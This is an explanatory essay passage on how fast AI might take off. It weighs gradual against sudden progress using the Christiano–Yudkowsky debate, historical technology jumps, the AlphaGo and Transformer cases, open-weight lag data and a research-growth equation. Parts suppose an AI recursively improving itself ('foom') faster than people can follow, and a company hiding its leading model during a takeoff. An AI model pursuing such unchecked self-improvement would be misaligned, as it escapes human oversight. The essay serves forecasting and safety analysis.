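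Shah's answer supports a weaker version of Christiano's first belief. A long record of technologies that took hard work justifies a low initial probability of a jump, but good evidence about intelligence could raise it a great deal. Yudkowsky thinks the difference between people and chimpanzees is such evidence, and Christiano does not.

### From an innovation to an industry

If Christiano is right about work and rewards, AI progress should become steadier as the field grows, partly because variation among many independent improvements averages out. Suppose a year's progress is the sum of *n* independent improvements whose sizes have a standard deviation equal to their average. The standard deviation of the year's total is then 1/√*n* of its average, which is 50% with four improvements a year and 5% with 400. Christiano had this law of large numbers in mind when he said that deep learning,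 the training of large neural networks, was already fairly predictable.

Researchers also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Christiano thought that new ideas in AI increasingly helped no more than a modest increase in model size would have. He estimated that even the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, was only about a factor of three ahead of the LSTM, an older design, when the LSTM had received the same routine fixes.

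This arithmetic fails if one improvement is far larger than the others. If 399 improvements add one unit each and the 400th adds 1,000, that one supplies 71% of the total. More researchers would find it sooner, but the jump would be just as large. A large field therefore progresses smoothly only if its gains are spread across many insights. Yudkowsky also suggested that a decisive method might barely help with the tasks people already measure, and improve much faster on others that few people care about yet. Christiano conceded that transformers had appeared before researchers began testing AI on the tasks where transformers help a lot.

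As a field grows, it also gets harder for a newcomer to overtake. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed that much of their disagreement was about whether AGI would be like an innovation or like an industry. Christiano thinks innovations start small, and that many people are improving them by the time they have a large effect. In 2021 he put research spending at around $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he expected it to reach trillions. He thought that by the time AI took over improving AI, the companies that develop and make AI and its hardware would probably account for 10% to 20% of the world's output. Anyone trying to leap ahead would have to compete with everything those companies had already learned. He therefore grew increasingly confident that transformative AI would be "a giant industry rather than an innovation".

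Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for this account, and Christiano called them the outer limit of what he found plausible for AI. They came from the country with the most to spend. By his figures, the United States paid for about 35% of the world's munitions during World War II, and the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought the bombs would have needed a few more years and tens of billions more to give significantly more destruction for the money. The bomb is therefore a poor model for a surprise by a small team, though it is a good example of a weapon with no close predecessor.

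Yudkowsky's main reply was that a field can be well funded even if the research that leads to AGI gets little money. Christiano answered that the two are hardly separate. A technique that helps with general problem-solving should also help with what people already do with AI, so companies would find it and pay for it. This argument is convincing if AGI comes from improving current methods, but it does not rule out a method like the one Byrnes expects, which would be useless for almost everything until it was nearly complete.

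Christiano also said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if investors had spent $100 billion on AI research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. AI would then be in the same position as Go was when DeepMind arrived, with many cheap gains available and suddenly enough money to make them all.

### Could GPT-3 have improved itself?

Christiano applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. For any AI, he proposed asking how long it would take to "foom" without human help. He expected this time to fall smoothly and guessed that it would halve every year. The table shows the result, starting with a hypothetical AI that would need 16 years.

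| Year built | Years the AI needs | Year it would finish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

The first AI in the table could improve itself, but letting it try would be pointless because human researchers would build something better long before it finished. The first AIs to finish would be those that need a year or two. An AI that needed only two hours would not exist until about year 16, long after the takeoff was over, so Christiano saw no way for takeoff to begin with one.

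He also extended this curve back to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. He said that GPT-3 would foom after very little engineering work, but much more slowly than humanity did, and that the process would keep accelerating. He admitted that one could fairly call this false, because the computers would break before GPT-3 worked out how to repair them, and it would run out of metal before it learned to mine more. But AI will be able to repair its computers faster than they break well before it can outpace human civilisation, and he thought only the later threshold mattered. An AI takes over its own improvement when it can do the work faster than everyone else is doing it. He guessed that early humans passed a similar threshold because they were just clever enough to build a civilisation in the few hundred thousand years that evolution would have needed to produce a cleverer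 species.

Eight days earlier, Christiano had made a more modest claim. He agreed with Yudkowsky that GPT-3 as it stood would not foom, because it would just keep producing web pages. He said that building a self-improving AI at that level would be a big engineering project, which nobody was attempting because the result would be uselessly slow. This is hard to reconcile with his later claim that it would take very little engineering, and nobody can run the experiment. Yudkowsky did not believe GPT-3 would succeed even if it had 2³⁰ (about a billion) times as long as an AI built thirty years later, which is the ratio if the time needed halves every year. Christiano noted that returns would diminish badly over such a long run.

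The claim about GPT-3 came out of Christiano's question about whether GPT-3 would foom if people put another five person-years of engineering into it. He hoped the question would get to the heart of the disagreement, but Yudkowsky could not tell which of them was supposed to answer yes. Yudkowsky thought five person-years would be enough to start from scratch, given a textbook from the future, and that the textbook's advice would be to discard GPT-3.

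For Yudkowsky, then, knowledge separates present AI from AI that can improve itself, and with the right knowledge the effort is trivial. For Christiano, the difference is mostly speed, which ordinary improvements will supply. But a gradualist can accept everything Yudkowsky said about the textbook. A textbook on making modern computer chips would also have saved engineers in 1960 an enormous amount of work, and it would contain thousands of results that a large industry paid to discover. The two sides disagree about how much work it takes to write such a book, and whether someone with only the first half could build anything worth selling. If a few pages hold nearly all the value, a small team might write it. If the value is spread over thousands of pages, writing it will take an industry, which will have products to sell at every stage.

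Cotra described what Christiano agreed was probably his most important disagreement with Yudkowsky. Both men think that early AIs could not foom in any amount of time and that later ones could. Yudkowsky expects the first AI that can foom to do so quickly, while Christiano expects it to need a long time and later AIs to need less. Christiano's conclusion about takeoff does not depend on GPT-3 having been able to foom given enough time. It fails only if the first AI that can improve itself at all can already do so quickly, as Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile suggests.

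### Hanson's many tools

Hanson argued for gradual progress in the 2008 posts that he and Yudkowsky later published as a book. He imagined a company called UberTool that would keep its best tools to itself and use them to make better tools, until its costs were so low that it could enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, he wrote, but these bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and no more than three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

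Hanson thinks ability comes from a large stock of tools and knowledge. In a post called *I Heart Cyc*, he praised Cyc, a project the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to enter everyday knowledge into a computer by hand. Hanson thought an AI's power would depend more on how much it knew than on a clever design. In *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014), he imagined someone in the year 1000 who hears that a powerful thing called "industry" is coming and pictures a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Real industry needed thousands of inventions and thousands of people to use them. Hanson regards intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks, so he sees no single thing that one project could change to improve it.

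Hanson also expected competitors to share most of what they learned. One form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of its rivals, but the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily, partly because people had come to share more standards. Firms also benefit when the companies they supply succeed.

Language models have weakened the first part of this argument. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2021 that Hanson had expected separate systems for separate subjects, and that GPT-3 was far more general than that. The same design and training method worked for translation, programming and many other tasks. Hanson was right, though, that AI would need an immense amount of knowledge. Cyc's staff typed it in, while language models learn it from text, but in both cases people had to work it out first. Any company with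 enough computers can train its models on much the same text, which also supports Hanson's expectation that several competitors would be at a similar level. Whether they also share their methods depends on how well they keep secrets.

### How far ahead the leader gets

Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the 2008 debate, thinks Hanson expects AI projects to be more evenly matched than competitors usually are. Shulman prefers to start from data on how far innovators lead their rivals and how firms divide markets. He told Christiano and colleagues that such data suggest the leader in an advanced technology is months to a few years ahead, and that a few firms take most of the market, often with one clearly dominant. But the leader cannot slow down for years while others innovate and still stay ahead, unless it has some special protection, such as a product that people use because everyone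 else does. By Shulman's account, Hanson replies that AI must be very diverse to contribute so much to the economy, and that this diversity requires many specialised companies.

Shulman was responding to Yudkowsky, who said that Apple could offer almost any amount of money for a successor to Steve Jobs and still not find anyone 90% as good. Yudkowsky argued that a gradualist would have expected Jobs to have plenty of near-equals among billions of people, and asked why gradualists should be trusted about a handful of AI projects.

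Shulman thought ordinary statistics could explain the gap. If a job needs someone in the top 0.1% for each of three unrelated qualities, only one person in a billion qualifies, or about eight people in the world. Markets magnify the differences, because a slightly better manager is worth far more to a large company than to a small one. The best can therefore be far ahead of the rest even though each quality varies smoothly and nobody has crossed a threshold. This answers Yudkowsky's challenge, but it also somewhat weakens the case for gradualism, because AI projects need several rare qualities at once too, and there are far fewer projects than people.

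Shulman's estimate comes from technologies that improve at a human pace, but a six-month lead is a much bigger advantage when capability doubles every month. Followers might also catch up faster if they have similar AI to help them. So his figures may be right about how far ahead the leader will be when takeoff begins, but be little help in predicting its lead when takeoff ends.

### Slow adoption

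Christiano expects a gradual takeoff to end in explosive growth, but Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, do not. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity and computers did. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Methods may improve quickly, but adoption can go only as fast as organisations, habits and laws change. Factory owners, for example, gained little when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came decades later, after they redesigned whole factories around electricity.

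Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because an AI that does well in its developer's tests may do badly in use. They cite a sepsis prediction tool made by Epic, a company that sells software to hospitals. The tool seemed accurate when Epic tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Yudkowsky also expects slow adoption, as his objection to measuring takeoff by output shows, so slow adoption in hospitals and on the roads is not evidence against a sudden jump.

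An AI company can also adopt its own AI whenever it likes. In 2021, Cotra pointed out that Google already used machine learning to divide work among its chips, and programmers were starting to use Codex for routine code. She thought huge gains could come from lightly regulated industries that don't deal with the public, such as software and hardware research, manufacturing and shipping. Christiano likewise thought that housing and healthcare would matter little at the start of explosive growth. If AI improves mainly through work in those lightly regulated industries, hospitals could take thirty years to adopt it without slowing its progress.

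Slow adoption of AI does not imply slow improvement in AI itself, because the people who build AI are also among the quickest to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that hospitals, schools and courts will adopt AI slowly, but to conclude that AI will improve slowly, they also need to show that something limits AI research. The limit they propose is that AI will have to learn much of what it needs from experience in the real world, where trials take time and mistakes can have serious consequences.

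## How often does one insight cause a jump, and how long does it stay secret?

Suppose AI researchers find about a hundred small, independent improvements a year, and each makes their methods 3% more efficient. Together, these multiply efficiency by 1.03¹⁰⁰, or about 19. Now suppose researchers instead find one big idea a year on average, at random times, and each multiplies efficiency by 19. Over many decades the two kinds of progress are equally fast, but the second varies much more from year to year.

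Luck hardly matters when progress comes from small improvements. If they also arrive at random, about two years in three will have between 90 and 110 of them, and efficiency will rise by a factor of 14 to 26 in those years. When progress depends on big ideas, more than a third of years will have none.

| Big ideas found in a year | Chance | Growth in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 37% | none |
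| 1 | 37% | 19-fold |
| 2 | 18% | 361-fold |
| 3 or more | 8% | at least 6,859-fold |

A secret also gives a company a much larger lead in the second case. Hiding one small improvement puts it about four days ahead of its rivals, because 3% is a hundredth of a year's progress, while hiding a big idea puts it a year ahead until someone else finds or copies the idea. Real progress mixes small and large ideas, so the dispute is about the proportions.

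### The 2021 argument over secrets

In the group conversation of September 2021, Bensinger asked whether the Wright brothers had known a secret in Thiel's sense, or whether many people could see that somebody might build such a machine and the brothers were the ones who cared enough to do it without much prospect of profit. Yudkowsky guessed that Christiano would agree that they had known a secret, but only because the industry was tiny and the first aeroplane was worth almost nothing. Christiano said they "knew a bit of stuff", and repeated his view that valuable inventions take a lot of work and attract a lot of people.

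Nuclear weapons fit that view less well because the first ones already mattered enormously. Bensinger attributed the huge project they took to physics, since a bomb needs rare materials and large factories to produce them. If physics had made bombs easier to build, one researcher might have worked out how to do it alone, much as Andrew Wiles spent seven years secretly proving Fermat's Last Theorem. To explain why he gave the record of other technologies little weight, Bensinger pointed out that most shops don't sell books, yet a customer in a bookshop doesn't worry that it might have none. He added that general intelligence had already taken over the world once, when humans evolved.

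Shah used an example to explain why he still started from the historical record. If all you know about Alice is that she is American, you would put the chance that she keeps a fake skeleton hidden in her home below 10%. Learning that she runs a haunted house every Halloween would raise your estimate a lot. Shah had not yet learned anything about AI that justified a similar change to his estimate.

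Bensinger said he could understand somebody giving a sudden jump a 25% chance, but not how an argument from the history of technology could lower it to 5%. His bookshop comparison, though, assumes that AGI will resemble the arrival of humans. If we already knew that, we could ignore telescopes and steam engines, but Shah was asking whether AGI will resemble the arrival of humans or be a larger version of the AI that people already have.

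Karnofsky suggested testing whether secrets are common by looking at the record of Thiel, a very successful investor who searches for them professionally. Thiel has backed many companies that hoped to transform a physical technology. Karnofsky did not think any had come close, although some had made money by doing something far less exciting. This is evidence against large secrets in physical technology, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because AI is mostly software and an investor's record in software might look different.

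Yudkowsky's example of Steve Jobs's missing successor came from his own experience. He had spent years writing essays in the hope of producing more people with his abilities, assuming that the world must contain many people who nearly had them. He thought this had largely failed, and he stopped trusting arguments that something must have close equivalents. Shulman attributed such gaps to ordinary statistics. Christiano saw no reason to treat differences between people as evidence about technology, and expected future progress in a field to resemble its past progress. Ngo asked whether Jobs had really searched for a successor other than Tim Cook, and noted that Apple's share price looked very healthy under Cook.

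Karnofsky offered another explanation, that people who enter a field early stay ahead of more talented latecomers because they have more experience. If so, an AI company might keep a lead without any secret idea, because its staff know hundreds of small things that nobody has written down.

### Counting jumps in the history of technology

Both sides were relying on impressions of how often technologies jump. AI Impacts had tried to count the jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which it kept expanding until 2020. Grace and her colleagues looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, asked other people for suggestions and collected data on 38 trends.

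The researchers measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a record stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later somebody reaches 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years, so the new record is 95 years early. They counted jumps of more than ten years and called those of more than 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point obviously departed from it.

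Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years' progress, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. On average, large and robust jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress. That share is the closest the study comes to measuring insight concentration, but a jump can happen without an insight. For example, a city can break the record for the tallest building by paying for a much taller one.

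The researchers chose trends in which they suspected jumps, so AI Impacts treats these figures as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Nuño Sempere, who tried to survey technologies without this bias, still found a rate of about 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, because people had been working on AI for sixty years and had probably made the easiest discoveries, and because Yudkowsky was predicting a jump near human level rather than at any point in AI's development.

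Jumps were also much rarer in the things people ultimately wanted. The study had 16 trends for single features of a product, such as the height of a building or the size of a ship, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Another six trends, which measured how well a product did its main job, had two jumps in total, neither of them large. Nuclear weapons show the same difference within one technology. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but the researchers found no clear improvement in destruction per dollar. Their evidence on cost was weak, however. These results support Christiano's expectation that progress will be smooth where people are paying for it, but six trends are too few to establish a rule.

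Whether a change counts as a jump also depends on the expected trend. The tonnage of Royal Navy warships had eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 if one expects steady or exponential growth, but none of more than ten years' progress if one expects growth that keeps accelerating. Observers of AI will face the same problem, because a sudden jump and smooth, accelerating growth can look alike while they are happening.

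A threshold of ten years is also too high to catch the jumps that would matter in AI. The compute used to train notable models has been growing about fourfold a year, so ten years' growth is more than a millionfold. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that Soares compared to the Wright brothers' aeroplane, did not count as a jump of ten years, but the researchers had only two years of earlier results to compare it with. The researchers would not have counted a jump of two or three years in their totals, even though it could have put one company far ahead.

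### AlphaGo and the earlier Go programs

Before AlphaGo, progress in software looked fairly smooth. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) found that algorithms tended to improve in small steps from year to year. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found that the best chess programs never jumped ahead by more than ten years' worth of progress between 1984 and 2018, though a four-year jump in 2008 stood out.

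In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European Go champion, five games to none, becoming the first program to beat a professional without a handicap. Five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend. *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, a page on a personal wiki, quotes his argument that AlphaGo contained very little new technology and still broke the trend in playing strength. He saw it as a real case of the system with nineteen of the twenty insights.

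Brundage (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, was less surprised by AlphaGo. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by only about a year. Progress then slowed but picked up again before AlphaGo appeared. Go programmers began using neural networks in late 2014, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. One or two people at Facebook built such a program, and it rose by two or three amateur grades in a few months. The basic idea was therefore not secret, although DeepMind had found a better way to use it.

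DeepMind also had far more people and computers. Its team had 15 to 20 members, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. At one event in November 2014, earlier Go programs had run on laptops with two processor cores. Extra hardware alone raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to over 3,000, the difference between a good amateur and a professional. The new methods also mattered, because AlphaGo beat earlier programs even without searching ahead through possible moves. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that nobody could say whether it was ahead of a trend adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

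AlphaGo is therefore a good example of a jump but a poor example of a secret insight. As Christiano argued, much of the jump came from a rich company entering a field that others had neglected. Nobody can do the same in AI research now, because rich companies are already there.

An earlier episode in computer Go is a better example of what one idea can do. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors hardly improved Go programs, according to computer-go.info. Then programmers adopted a search method called UCT, which could divide its work among many processors, and more hardware made programs stronger again. The method helped more each time computers got cheaper, so anyone who measured its benefit in 2006 would have greatly underestimated how much it would help by 2015.

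### How much of AI's progress came from the Transformer?

Something similar seems to have happened in language models. Ho and colleagues had estimated that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

They began with ablation experiments, which remove or replace one part of a system to see how much worse it gets. They changed one component of a small Transformer at a time, such as the procedure that adjusts its numbers during training, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Most changes made less than a twofold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but all the changes together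 gave only 7.9-fold. The hundred independent improvements in the opening example would therefore probably combine to give less than a 19-fold gain in practice.

Next, the researchers trained models of several sizes using both the Transformer and the LSTM, the design it replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth as much compute as the LSTM to reach a modest level of accuracy, and a twenty-ninth as much to reach a higher one. They extended this trend and estimated an advantage of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. They did the same for 2023, when developers were using about 10²² arithmetic operations to train a model. The table gives their breakdown of the total gain at that scale. The factors multiply, so the shares are calculated from their logarithms.

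| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Change from LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

This is far more concentrated than Christiano expected when he estimated the Transformer's advantage over an equally refined LSTM at about threefold. The experiments do not fully settle the comparison, because researchers have spent years learning to train large Transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for the LSTMs might narrow the gap.

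Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. If many small improvements made up the difference, the Transformer's share would fall from 72% to 59%. And the estimate for 2023 relies on a long extrapolation, because the largest model they trained had only 29 million adjustable numbers. One idea seems to have supplied a large part of the gain, but the 72% figure is too uncertain to rely on.

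Much of the gain was available at once, since the Transformer's estimated advantage over the LSTM was already 77-fold at the scale of 2017's training runs. The rest came more gradually. By the researchers' figures, that advantage roughly doubles each time training compute grows tenfold, so it kept rising as developers paid for larger training runs. Part of what looked like a steady flow of new ideas after 2017 may therefore have been one idea becoming more valuable as spending rose. This evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that a single insight can matter more than hundreds of others, but also the gradualists' view that it took an industry to get the full value out of this one.

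The next such idea might bring even more of its gain at once. When the Transformer appeared in 2017, nobody was doing training runs on the scale of 2023. The same extrapolation implies that if researchers had discovered it only in 2023, when companies already had the computers, they could have gained a factor of about 350 almost at once. Large companies now have far more compute than they had in 2023, so a new design that beats the Transformer mainly at large scale could bring a sudden jump to whoever has the most computers, but not to a small team without them.

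An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a brilliant idea would have little effect until its owner had built more data centres, which outsiders could see being built.

Ideas of this kind are also hard to recognise. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a design might do worse than its rivals in small experiments and better in large ones. A company could publish such a design without realising its value, and readers could ignore it for the same reason. The secret would then be the result of a large experiment, which only companies that can afford to run one could discover.

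### Reasoning models

The study by Gundlach and colleagues ends in 2023, so it leaves out the largest change in method since then, the development of *reasoning models*. OpenAI released the first of these, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Developers train reasoning models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and the models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering.

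Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the later data. On three of the measures, two straight lines described the data best, one for models without reasoning and one for reasoning models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On Epoch AI's main index, which combines many tests, the best models had gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

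This broke the trend, but the initial jump was small by historical standards. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about ten times as much training compute. Training compute has recently grown about fourfold a year, so developers would have needed about 20 months to gain that much from larger training runs. That jump is too small to have counted in AI Impacts' study of historical jumps. The faster progress afterwards mattered more, and it has precedents in that study. In 1987, for example, a new family of superconductors raised the growth in record temperatures from 0.4 degrees a year to 5.7.

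The acceleration may be narrower than these figures suggest. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and companies have worked hardest. Epoch AI found no acceleration on the fourth measure, which gives models unusual programming problems and only five attempts, though it had only about a year of earlier data. Developers also made several changes around the same time, including letting models use much more compute on each answer, so one insight may not explain the whole acceleration.

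Part of it may also have been temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, looks at the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long people need for them. This length had been doubling every seven months, but from 2024 it doubled about every three and a half months. The post argues that companies could expand the new kind of training very quickly because they had spent so little on it at first, and that progress should slow down again once it took up a large part of their budgets. On this account, companies used up the easy gains from the insight within two or three years. Anthropic's models had not slowed down by autumn 2026, when the evaluation group METR estimated that they were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025.

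The method did not stay secret for long. OpenAI had not explained how it trained o1, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts R1 130 days behind the first closed model with an equal score, which dates that model to 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released its first reasoning models. By the end of March 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro had also passed o1 on Epoch AI's index. One of the most important ideas in AI since the Transformer therefore gave OpenAI a public lead of four to seven months. Its real lead was probably longer, since it must have had the method for some time before releasing o1.

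### How long does a lead last?

The same comparison is possible for AI in general. Some companies release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The best models are usually *closed*, so people can use them only through the developer's service. The time an open-weight model takes to match an earlier closed one is a rough measure of how long a leading company's advantage lasts.

For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as well. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, which was 93 days behind the first closed model to reach its level. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Most of the major open-weight models he lists were two to six months behind when they came out.

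Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI put it at four months for early 2026. In computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a larger gap as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own security tests, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

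The measured gap depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the longer figure is probably closer to the real gap. The full range of estimates, about two to ten months, is at the short end of Shulman's estimate that leaders in advanced technology are months to a few years ahead.

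These figures measure how long it takes to copy an advance, which can be far quicker than discovering it. A follower already knows that the advance is possible and roughly what it does. It can hire people who worked on the original, read whatever the leader has published and train its own model on the answers of the leader's model, which is called *distillation*. It may also need less computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

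An idea that took twenty years to find could therefore take four months to copy. Short lags are compatible with Yudkowsky's belief that progress depends on a few rare insights, but they count against the further claim that whoever finds one can keep it secret for long.

The lags are also an imperfect measure of secrecy. They can overstate how long a method stayed secret, because a follower may understand it and still need months to get enough chips to use it. They can also understate it, because Raschka compares only public models, and a company may have had a better one privately for months. This second problem could become much more serious during a takeoff, because a company that believed it had found the decisive idea might use its new model only for its own research. Rivals could not distil a model they had no access to, and they might not know it existed.

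A four-month lead could be decisive in a takeoff that lasted four months, but it would probably matter little in one that lasted five years.

### A secret in a heavily studied field

A better test of how hard discovery is would be a problem that many capable people had worked on for decades without solving it. Speeding up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, is such a problem. Engineers use the transform constantly in audio, images and communications. The fast method that has been standard since 1965 takes a number of steps proportional to *n* log *n* for a signal with *n* points, and for decades nobody found a method whose number of steps grew more slowly.

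In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-discovered algorithms that need very slightly fewer steps, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported at the time. In November the company proved that the best possible algorithm in the standard theoretical model takes about *n*√(log *n*) operations. After sixty years, a heavily studied field with enormous practical importance still had an improvement left to discover, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that crowded fields have little left to find.

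Its practical value is much less certain. For a signal with a million points, log *n* is about 20 and its square root about 4.5. The new method would therefore be at most about 4.5 times as fast if both formulas had the same constant factor, and 5.5 times for a billion points. A larger constant in the new method could easily cancel the gain. The theoretical model also counts only arithmetic, whereas real computers spend much of their time moving data around. Engineers had already spent decades making the old method fast in practice, which may be why the remaining secret interested mathematicians more than engineers.

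## When does AI research done by AI keep accelerating?

As researchers use up the easy ideas in a field, each further improvement takes more work. But when AI does the research, an improvement that makes the software more efficient also lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers. Progress speeds up if the second effect outweighs the first. The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that can be used to compare them, and much of the recent work on AI takeoff starts from it.

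### The growth equation

Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that A doubles when the same work takes half as much compute. Let L be the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is then

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where ^ means "to the power of" and the constant δ (delta) sets how productive researchers are in general.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them try the same things or get in each other's way.

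The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a research staff of fixed size would improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.75, that percentage falls by about 40% each time A doubles.

With human researchers, a company has to keep hiring to make up for this fall. If AI does all the research, the workforce grows by itself. The amount of labour is the compute C that the company uses to run AI researchers, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so L = C × A. Putting this into the equation gives

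dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). With C fixed, only A changes. The growth rate therefore rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, and falls if λ is smaller. If they are equal, A grows exponentially at a constant rate.

The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research effort*, r. When research labour grows steadily, efficiency A eventually grows r times as fast, so each doubling of labour doubles efficiency r times. If r is 1.5, doubling the labour eventually multiplies efficiency by about 2.8. When AI does all the research, that efficiency gain also multiplies the labour by about 2.8, more than the doubling that produced it. Progress therefore accelerates if r is above 1.

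Ord uses r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1+λ−β, which is called p here to avoid confusion. Both r and p have their threshold at 1, but their values usually differ. For example, λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5 give r = 1.5 and p = 1.25.

### Two worked cases

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, each doubling takes 0.84 times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.11 times as long. The table shows both cases, starting with a six-month doubling.

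| Doublings completed | Total gain in efficiency | Months needed if r = 1.5 | Months needed if r = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2-fold | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 22 | 37 |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 31 | 100 |
| 20 | about 1 million-fold | 36.5 | 383 |

In the first case, the twentieth doubling takes only a week. Infinitely many doublings fit into about 38 months, because 6 + 5.0 + 4.2 + … adds up to 6/(1 − 0.84). The curve has a *vertical asymptote* at that point, which means that A exceeds every finite number before then. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Something else will limit A first, and the curve is useful only if it fits well until then. In the second case, progress never stops, but a millionfold gain takes 32 years.

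The value of r does not determine how fast the process starts. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every figure in the table would be a sixth as large. The case with r = 0.8 would then reach a thousandfold gain in 17 months, even though it is slowing down, well before the case with r = 1.5 and a six-month first doubling.

The acceleration might start very quickly, because a company that automated research would suddenly have far more researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate that OpenAI has enough computers to generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that an AI generates about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a human researcher a day. That gives the equivalent of roughly 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower.

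Suppose a company goes from 2,000 human researchers to 20 million AI researchers of the same quality. With λ = 0.6, progress immediately becomes 250 times as fast. If efficiency had been doubling every six months, the next doubling takes less than a day. Even with r = 0.8, a millionfold gain takes under seven weeks.

That result is hard to believe, and the equation is probably at fault. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that the equation has no limit on how much research people or AIs can do at the same time. An unlimited number of brilliant researchers could not make unlimited progress in five minutes, because experiments take time to run and some ideas depend on earlier ones. Jones wrote the equation for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, and nobody knows whether it still holds when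 that number grows 10,000-fold.

### How large is r?

Nobody can measure r directly, because AI has never done all of the research. Economists and AI researchers instead estimate it by comparing how fast software improved with how fast human research effort grew. Ho and Whitfill did this for language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). They used the number of published papers in each field as a rough measure of effort and took the rate of improvement from earlier studies.

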